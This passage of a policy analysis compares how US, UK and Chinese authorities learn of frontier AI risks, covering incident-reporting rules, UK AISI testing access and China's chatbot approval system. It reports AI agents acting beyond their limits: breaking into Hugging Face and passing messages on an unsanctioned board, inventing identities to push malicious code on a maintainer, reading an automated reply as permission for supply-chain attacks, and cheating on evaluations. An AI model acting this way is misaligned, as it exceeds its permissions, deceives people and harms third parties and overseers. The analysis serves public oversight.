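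Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing high-level summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. They propose that companies report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This would help keep the summaries current, although each company would still decide which of its updates were major.

Charnock and colleagues also define internal deployment more broadly than Kwon and Casper, who mean systems available only inside the company. The broader definition includes any model that does privileged work there, such as writing training code, even if customers can use it too. It suits international transparency better because a foreign government may have tested the public version of a model thoroughly and still not know that the developer lets the same model modify its successor's training data.

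Some of the proposed answers would be easier to share with other countries than others. The share of computing devoted to internal research could reveal a company's strategy, and Charnock and colleagues worry that publishing a sudden increase might push competitors to speed up. Information about whether a company has tested its monitors is less commercially valuable and more relevant to another country's safety. If Congress or a state specified what these summaries must contain, it could separate the two kinds of answer from the start, giving officials a version they could share.

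### What Washington asked for in October 2026

Federal officials moved towards incident reporting after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026) says in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force is looking at a wide range of events, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

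Hoefer identifies no statute that authorizes the demand, though it is worded like law. Neither the June order nor a White House task force can create an enforceable reporting duty unless Congress has granted the power. The task force later put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents, so it apparently had no settled procedure when it told them to report immediately.

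Companies may still obey. The administration used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market, and it buys AI services from several developers, so it has ways to punish a company that stays silent. But officials who rely on this sort of pressure can't know what they are missing. A company can quietly decide that an event was not an "incident" without breaking the law, as it clearly would by ignoring a statutory deadline.

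On 16 October, the day after the task force's first formal meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in most official documents. CAISI therefore appears in the guidance as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

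Under the guidance, control incidents include significant uninstructed actions that breach an operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in charge. An action can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* highlights the word "uninstructed", which excludes actions that an adversary caused, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a web page the agent read. A control incident originates in the AI system, whereas a conventional cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. The visa applications were therefore a control incident even though nobody had hacked anything. The guidance also gives physical and financial examples, such as operating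 machinery without authorisation or making an unauthorised payment.

These definitions cover much more than California's. An agent that escaped its test environment and explored its surroundings without doing damage would count as an incident under the federal guidance, but California's law would require a report only if the deception clause applied. Under the guidance, after meeting any legal reporting duties, companies should share details of control incidents and near-misses with two federal bodies, CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. They should also notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, so a foreign victim could hear directly from the company.

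Several of the practices might shorten the detection lag. Companies should keep time-stamped logs that agents cannot tamper with, monitor agents' reasoning as well as their network traffic, plant "canaries" (decoys that raise an alarm when an agent strays outside its limits), and test their own monitors by attacking them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Federal testers are least likely to see these systems at work.

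Companies can decline to follow any of the guidance, and the fear of lawsuits gives them a reason to. According to a National Law Review article, the guidance does not address legal privilege, the rules that keep some communications with lawyers out of court, and companies should run investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate. Following that advice may produce more cautious reports. The liability shield that Kolt and colleagues recommended would address the problem but would need legislation.

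California's law has an unusual way of giving federal guidance some legal force. The emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it breaks California law if it fails to do so. The federal standard need not require reports to California. The October practices are unlikely to qualify as written, because they make reporting SI-specific details optional. If federal agencies added a firm deadline and California accepted it, developers could report directly to the federal government and face a state penalty for failing to do so.

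### Bills, investigations and share sales

Three further bills were before Congress in December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the American AI Security Act. None had become law, so none required developers to report anything. The two-year Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

The AI Kill Switch Act would exclude structured testing from reporting. Testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and reporting every success would soon give the agency more than it could read. But agents have also escaped from test environments into real systems, as several developers disclosed in 2026. If the exclusion still applies after an escape, it would leave out some of the events that a foreign government most needs to hear about. A better exclusion would stop applying once an agent leaves the test environment.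 The exclusion in California's deception clause is narrower than a general exemption for testing, since it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself.

The Vanguard USA also describes a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. A duty tied to defence contracts would be easier to enforce because a supplier that broke it could lose business, but it would not cover developers that don't sell to the Pentagon. It might also exclude control incidents if "security incident" has its usual meaning of an attack on the company's own systems.

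The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can already order companies to produce documents and answer written questions under oath. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC could learn more about a particular incident than any of the state offices, but its investigations usually start after something has gone wrong, and it must keep most of what it collects confidential. A 2006 law lets it share some material with foreign law enforcement agencies that are investigating consumer fraud and similar practices. The law is a precedent for sharing information abroad that companies were compelled to provide, though its purpose is very different from sending an urgent warning about an AI agent.

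American law also requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the significant risks to its business in a registration statement, which Anthropic filed in October 2026. Once listed, a company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general grants a delay on grounds of national security or public safety. Foreign governments can read these filings as soon as the American government can. But securities law protects investors, so a company may not have to disclose that its agent entered a foreign ministry's files if the incident didn't affect the company's finances.

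### The Hugging Face breach under each text

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The deadlines in the table run from that date. The table applies the laws and guidance as if they had been in force, to show what they would have added.

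| Law, bill or guidance | Status in July 2026 | Would the breach have been reportable? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Revoked | Not as an incident | Commerce Department | No incident deadline |
| California SB 53 | In force | Only if the deception clause applied | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, effective 2027 | Uncertain, for similar reasons | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 23 July |
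| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, incident reporting from 2028 | Uncertain, and the test setting may exclude it | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 23 July, or earlier if OpenAI already had a reasonable belief |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Only if officials requested relevant material | Energy Department | On request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not law | Doubtful, because it excludes structured testing | No duty in force | None |
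| FRONTIER Act and American AI Security Act | Not law | No duty in force | No duty in force | None |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Not yet published | Yes, as a control incident | CAISI and the NSA, as well as Hugging Face | No binding deadline |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Not yet made | Yes | Federal officials | Immediately, with no known penalty |

Lawyers could dispute whether California's law covers the breach. It apparently killed and injured nobody, and no public evidence suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the breach and found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. California could argue that the agents were deceiving the company to get around its controls. OpenAI could reply that they had broken the rules without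 deceiving anyone, or that their behaviour did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exclusion for evaluations would probably not settle the dispute, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. A developer might have a better defence in Illinois, where Hunton's summary describes a clause that applies only outside "a controlled test".

Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, before any of the dated deadlines. Officials could still have learned from a report by 23 July who was responsible and whether other systems were at risk, but that report would have gone to a state office. Only the October guidance and the task force's demand clearly cover the breach and send the information to Washington, and neither has a known penalty for a developer that doesn't report.

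## The United Kingdom, which has early access but few legal powers

No British law requires a developer to tell the government about a new model, its internal use or an incident. Developers deal with UK AISI voluntarily and it has no statutory power, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a statement by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Britain relies on expertise instead. The institute has over a hundred technical staff, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Its budget is roughly eight times that of CAISI, which gets about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

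Britain is the country where expert access is most likely to make up for a lack of legal power. So far it has done so for learning the capabilities of models that developers submit for testing. The government has learned much less from it about how companies use models internally and what goes wrong when they do.

### How Britain got access

Rishi Sunak's government obtained the first promises at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed that governments should help test their next models before and after release. The agreement was a statement by the summit's chair, with no legal force. China signed the summit's general declaration but did not join the statement on testing.

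UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. But Politico reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given it any unreleased models, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-release testing was an attractive idea but hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy testers in every country. He said Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

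Access then improved without legislation. In June 2024 Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The British testers shared their results with their American counterparts, who did not yet have their own access agreement, so the US government received an assessment of an American company's model from the UK. The two institutes had agreed in April to test models jointly and share access, and later that year they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together. UK AISI has since described continuing voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and started a partnership with Microsoft. It has announced nothing similar with Meta or xAI in its published updates.

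This history supports the case for voluntary access, since companies that had hesitated changed their minds without a law. But in the seven months between Bletchley and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, Anthropic released the Claude 3 generation of models without giving the British testers early access, which a legal duty could have required.

### What officials may say about the results

UK AISI has not published its access agreements. The government has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they are not legally binding and mostly cover broader aims such as economic growth and better public services. Outsiders don't know how long testers have with a model, whether a company can block publication, or whether Britain needs a company's consent before it passes results to a third country.

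Some general limits are public. When UK AISI explained its approach to evaluations in February 2024, it said it would publish only some results and withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also said that it was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe.

Test reports have tended to appear after a model's release, even when the testing came before it. The joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and the one on o1 about two weeks after OpenAI's release. UK AISI published a report on dangerous behaviour by GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, 25 days after the date AFP gives for the start of OpenAI's rollout. A foreign government that relies on these reports therefore gets no warning before a release. British ministers can learn of results sooner. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli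 İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, saw the results of a later test before the public did.

UK AISI also has an agreement to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and belongs to an international network of testing bodies. These arrangements should make it easier to share methods, but they do not necessarily let Britain pass on what a company has shown it in confidence.

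### What the testers have learned about capabilities

In April 2026 UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish. UK AISI and CAISI later used the same 32-step attack to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

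A newer checkpoint of the same model later finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete. UK AISI concluded that its estimate of what the best models can do may change even when no new model is released.

UK AISI then built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with help from an American security company. On 1 December 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). TRT Haber reports that UK AISI had expected to use the test for several months. OpenAI said the testers had used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the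 public version had stricter safeguards.

The result is limited because UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Without staff who could build such a test, the government would not have produced this warning even with a legal right to obtain GPT-6.2 Astra.

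Access has begun to extend beyond finished models. In July 2026 UK AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use on their own systems. Such work gives officials some first-hand knowledge of safety measures, but only at companies that grant them access.

### The runs of July 2026

Later that month, a control incident occurred in UK AISI's own testing. It was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

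Most of the actions were part of one long attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

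On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the agent's earliest actions had gone undetected for about three days. The institute was not monitoring the runs in real time and relied on general security monitoring to catch the problem.

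UK AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which was common practice in such tests. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack, but nobody had told them what they were allowed to do on the open internet. UK AISI also had some warning, because a week earlier it had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

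It published its findings on 4 August, a week after the discovery, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By then it had notified GitHub, the American platform that hosts the project, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. It had also contacted other affected parties. In its report, it mentions continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI but does not mention the US government, which it may have told privately.

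The British government's own staff discovered this incident, so it did not need a developer to report it. But UK AISI was running the agents and had set the limits they broke, as a developer usually would. Noticing its own incident, after three days, is little evidence that it would hear of one inside a company. There is no public sign that its access to OpenAI's models had alerted it to the break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month, or that its access to Anthropic's models had alerted it to the breaches Anthropic disclosed on 30 July.

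The incident did improve later testing. UK AISI built a simulation of similar circumstances and tested GPT-6 Astra in it before release. Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It sometimes asked for permission, received an automated reply to use its judgement, and treated this as approval. The safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised signs of a simulation.

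UK AISI concluded from these results that information about past incidents is valuable for testing how models behave. This is a strong argument against treating access as a substitute for reporting, because testers can recreate an incident only if they know it happened. UK AISI knew the details of this one because it took place on its own computers. If a developer does not disclose a similar incident, UK AISI may never think to test for it.

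### A British tester of American models

The most capable models that UK AISI tests come mainly from American companies, so the British government is usually a foreign government to the developers it knows most about. It gets information from them directly rather than through their home government.

Other countries benefit from UK AISI's reports. If officials did tell CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations, those reports became one of the few official public accounts of what American models can do. On 30 November Burnham offered the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). How much the institute could tell them about an unreleased American model would depend on unpublished agreements.

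Britain's access also depends on the US government allowing it. When the June directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, UK AISI probably lost access too, unless the company had a separate arrangement for government testers. Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI appears to have said publicly what happened. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, so any interruption lasted at most about six weeks.

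The American authorities may also have been involved in UK AISI's access to newer models. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that UK AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". It does not say that access had lapsed, and UK AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra by then.

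A British statute would not remove this dependence. If Parliament required Anthropic to submit its models and the US government forbade the company to export them, Anthropic would almost certainly obey Washington and, if necessary, leave the British market.

### Google DeepMind, a London company with an American owner

Google DeepMind is only a partial exception to Britain's reliance on foreign companies. It has its headquarters in London, but Google bought the original DeepMind in 2014, and their parent company, Alphabet, is based in California. British officials can easily visit its offices, but they have no special right to know what its staff are building.

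A dispute in 2025 showed how little the location helped. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published a first summary of its safety testing about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking openness commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release.

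Google, which had described the first version as experimental, maintained that it was keeping its public commitments. Without a legal definition of release, a company can decide for itself when its promises start to apply to a model the public can already use.

Relations seem to have improved afterwards. Google said in November 2025 that it had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, and the research memorandum followed in December. UK AISI has published separate reports on Claude, GPT and Kimi models, but its updates include no such report on a Gemini model. It may know a good deal about Gemini privately, but the public evidence shows only that it had access.

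California now has a clearer legal claim to some of this information than Britain does. Under SB 53, Google has to send summaries of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, including any developed in London, to the state's emergency office. In November 2026, when Burnham wanted to know what Google DeepMind was seeing in its research, he asked its chair, Demis Hassabis.

### Why ministers have not legislated

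Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the developers' voluntary commitments legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government later postponed the bill, reportedly because ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and keep Britain attractive to AI companies. Critics already thought the plan too narrow. A witness quoted in evidence published by Parliament complained that the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

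Ministers have also argued that expertise matters as much as law. In October 2026 Narayan cited the child labour laws of the early nineteenth century, which achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. The example supports the committee's side at least as well as the minister's, because the 1833 Act gave those inspectors the right to enter mills and question people under oath. UK AISI has far more specialists than the inspectorate had, but no comparable right.

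Others object to a new regulator more than to new duties. Lord Harper, a Conservative, told the House of Lords in June that existing regulators should apply common principles and weigh them against growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). At least 13 British regulators already have responsibilities touching on AI. Regulators told Parliament in February that their greatest difficulty was a lack of resources (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, 2026). That lack is a reasonable objection to giving them all more powers, but a weaker one for frontier AI, because Britain has already paid for the experts.

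The Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected the government's approach on 14 September 2026. It called for an AI bill with heavier obligations for riskier systems and a single regulator to enforce them, noting that existing regulators cannot test systems before release or stop a dangerous one. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that a government that waits to see what happens notices growing risks late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. The committee's main concerns, such as discrimination, privacy and redress, go well beyond what developers tell the state. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, point out that such a broad act would take time to write and that one body might lack specialist knowledge of every sector. They gave 14 November as the deadline for the government's reply, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

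In October the government said it would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the rules that accompany its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill covers essential services such as hospitals and energy companies, as well as data centres and managed IT providers, and gives them 24 hours to report a serious attack. On 30 November Burnham promised to pass the bill. He also proposed an international compact under which developers would report incidents quickly, but he did not announce a bill requiring them to.

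The cyber bill would help Britain mainly when it is the victim. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records, the hospital would have to report the attack, but it might not know which model was responsible or why the agent did it. The developer would know, but the bill would not require it to say. If the agent escaped from a test in California and entered a network in Canada, no British organisation would have anything to report.

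Kyle's plan to make voluntary commitments binding would protect access if a company changed its mind, but officials would learn little beyond what they already learn from companies that cooperate. They would learn more if developers had to report control incidents and near misses. UK AISI would then know what had gone wrong inside companies, and its testers already have the skill to check whether other models would behave the same way.

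## China, which has legal powers but no clear evaluator of dangerous capabilities

China has roughly the opposite arrangement to Britain's. A company must let officials examine a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public, and they can keep it offline until they are satisfied. But they mainly check what it says, above all about politics. No Chinese agency is publicly known to have both the skill and the clear authority to measure whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. The leadership may learn more through the Communist Party, state investors and the security services, but there is little public evidence of what it learns from them.

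### How a chatbot gets approved

The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued in July 2023. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* describes them as the world's first binding rules specifically for generative AI. Their filing requirement covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot and image generator.

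Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together how the process works from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. A developer typically goes through four steps:

1. It files its algorithm. Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies a filing rule from 2022, which gives a company 10 working days from the start of a service to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a report assessing the algorithm. Officials learn that the service exists and who is responsible for it. Lawyers called this step largely a formality.
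2. It assesses the model's security. Article 17 requires this too, but sets no number of days. The company runs the tests itself or pays an outside firm of its choice, so officials learn only what it reports.
3. It submits documents for a second, more demanding filing for large models. These include the security report, the user agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. They show how the company controls its model's answers.
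4. It creates test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office, which tries the model before launch or may pass the job to an outside agency. The company may have to retrain the model several times before officials accept it.

No regulation spells out the third and fourth steps, which grew out of administrative practice. Scholars therefore disagree about whether China has a registration or a licensing system. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many companies merely had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that regulators had turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots. But the lawyers also described procedures that changed constantly and differed between companies, so the details may have changed.

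By August 2024, 190 models had completed the process. The government does not publish failures, and a company that does not pass can always adjust its model and try again. One lawyer said the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full process for riskier models.

On paper, Chinese officials have stronger powers than any American or British agency. Article 19 of the Interim Measures also lets them inspect a service and require the company to explain its training data and how its algorithms work. But a test account normally shows a model as a customer would see it, with its safeguards switched on, so an official may confirm that a chatbot refuses a dangerous question without learning whether it could answer it. CAISI and UK AISI sometimes test models with the safeguards removed.

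### Thirty-one risks, mostly about content

The main technical standard for these assessments is *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, analyses the May 2024 draft, which became a national standard in 2025. The draft lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers political and other illegal content, such as material that undermines national unity. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for the service.

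Companies must guard most carefully against the first two groups. The required keyword library and the questions that a model must refuse to answer cover only those two. An earlier technical document, from February 2024, told developers to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware, or help make biological or chemical weapons. It did not explain how developers should watch for these abilities, and the drafters of the national standard dropped the passage.

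The draft standard specifies at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate above 95 per cent on those a model should refuse. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent, because provincial offices often demand more than the standard. Developers update the questions monthly to keep up with changes in censorship.

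A refusal rate is a reasonable measure of how often ordinary users will see a forbidden answer, but a poor guide to what a determined attacker could obtain. If a model refused a dangerous request 95 per cent of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). The refusal rate also doesn't measure whether an answer would help the attacker. The standard doesn't require red-teaming, although other Chinese standards deal with adversarial attacks.

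Regulators can measure political content thoroughly because they know what they are looking for and have long experience of controlling it online. The same offices could in principle ask about weapons or hacking, but they would need different tests and staff who could interpret the results.

### Models that the public never uses

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore use an unreleased model to write its software or train a successor without filing anything under these rules. California's SB 53 goes further than the Measures by requiring large developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use.

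The exemption also covers a model the company offers only abroad. Bit Wise suggests that some developers might launch overseas first while they wait for approval at home. Foreign customers would then use a model before the CAC had finished testing it.

China's AI ethics rules may cover unreleased models, because they don't depend on a public launch. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates the measures, which apply to AI research and development in China when the work may threaten human dignity, public order, life and health, or sustainable development. Under China's general ethics rules of 2023, organisations must also register their ethics committees and certain high-risk projects on a national platform. Projects that need extra review include algorithms that can mobilise the public and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people.

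An ethics committee that took this seriously could warn officials early about a worrying project. But the committee usually belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews, and a developer may not regard a general-purpose model as a highly autonomous decision system. It is not publicly known whether any Chinese developer has reported a dangerous capability this way.

### New frameworks and new duties

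In September 2025 two bodies under the CAC, the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as a significant advance on the 2024 version. The framework warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it discusses the loss of human control. It suggests keeping sensitive material about these weapons out of training data and building "circuit breakers" to stop a system in extreme situations. It also grades risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

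The framework isn't binding, and most of its influence will come through later standards. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules faster than the United States does. TC260 took only four months after the first framework to draft a plan for the standards that would implement it. Sheehan and Singer also say China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one, although the framework calls for a national system of safety assessment.

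Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework replaced the previous version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). A commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews says the new version treats AI agents and robots as separate categories of risk, grades risks on five levels, and discusses models that have deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. It would give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve high-risk actions. Chinese officials are aware of the dangers that concern Western testers. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called on 1 September for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

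The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. It commits the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks, and it raises the maximum fine for serious violations of the law's security duties to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. It does not name an agency to test frontier models, and its new article on AI sets out state policy without specifying anything developers must report.

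Providers have firmer duties once something has gone wrong. The Interim Measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and inform the authorities, and earlier rules on deepfakes contain a similar duty, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) notes. Providers must also report users who exploit a service for illegal activities. These duties could alert the authorities to a criminal using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, but are much less likely to alert them to a model that had started one by itself.

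Since November 2025, separate rules have required companies that run networks to report cybersecurity incidents above a certain severity. Most have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their supervisor and the police. If the incident is major, the provincial office then has an hour to inform the CAC in Beijing. The national government could therefore know of a major incident within five hours, whereas California gives developers 15 days to tell a state office.

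China's cybersecurity rules classify incidents by the damage they cause. The lowest reportable grade includes leaks of more than a million people's personal data and direct losses above 5 million yuan. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from a test and looked around a foreign company's files without damaging anything, the developer could argue that no reportable incident had occurred in China. The escape would probably count as a control incident under the American guidance of October 2026, which is voluntary.

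China has begun to write rules specifically for AI agents. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the industry ministry and the economic planning agency issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, which should mean that such behaviour is noticed sooner. The government is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

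### What "timely reporting" covers

Frontier AI regulation in China does not require regular red-teaming, according to Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute for AI law and governance at China University of Political Science and Law. She told the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance that it relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, reports her remarks.

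This is an informed view, but the newsletter relays only a phrase from a long conversation, and it is unclear whether she meant a legal duty or a professional expectation. The published rules suggest that for dangerous capabilities it is mostly an expectation. Providers must report illegal output and network operators must report damaging intrusions, but neither duty clearly applies to a team that discovers in a private test that its unreleased model can design a pathogen.

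China's Emergency Response Law might help fill the gap. According to a discussion of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, the law covers prevention, monitoring to catch emergencies early, and the government's response once one begins. It gives officials a general basis for monitoring AI risks, but they would still have to decide what developers should measure and which results should trigger a warning.

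In an April 2026 article for China Daily, Zhang defended the wider Chinese method of writing narrow rules as problems arise, arguing that this "small, fast and targeted" approach lets governance keep up with technology and preserves room for innovation. The method is fast. The export proposals of October 2026 came only a few months after Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. But the government needs a way to detect problems as they appear, and for frontier models it still depends heavily on the developers.

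### Export controls that need a tester

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, several of them defined by what a model can do. The proposal would ban exports of systems with high success rates at running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping test environments or copying themselves, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Other frontier models would need a licence if they met criteria such as having at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), using at least 10^26 training operations, or ranking in the top ten on a recognised leaderboard.

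A registration requirement applied immediately and lasts until the final list takes effect. Companies must register any export of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry beforehand, including transfers already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. Through registration, the ministry could learn about powerful models that had never gone through the CAC's filing process because their developers sold them only abroad.

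The proposed export curbs would still leave gaps, because they would not cover a model that stays inside a Chinese company. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the proposal exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and offers automatic licences for other open-source exports. If those licences require little more than a form, officials will learn a model's size and destination but not much about its dangers.

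The ban on dangerous cyber tools cannot work this way, because someone has to test whether a model escapes from a sandbox or copies itself. The ministry will either accept the developer's results or need a government body to check them. The proposal could therefore force Beijing to choose an evaluator, which it has not done in the frameworks.

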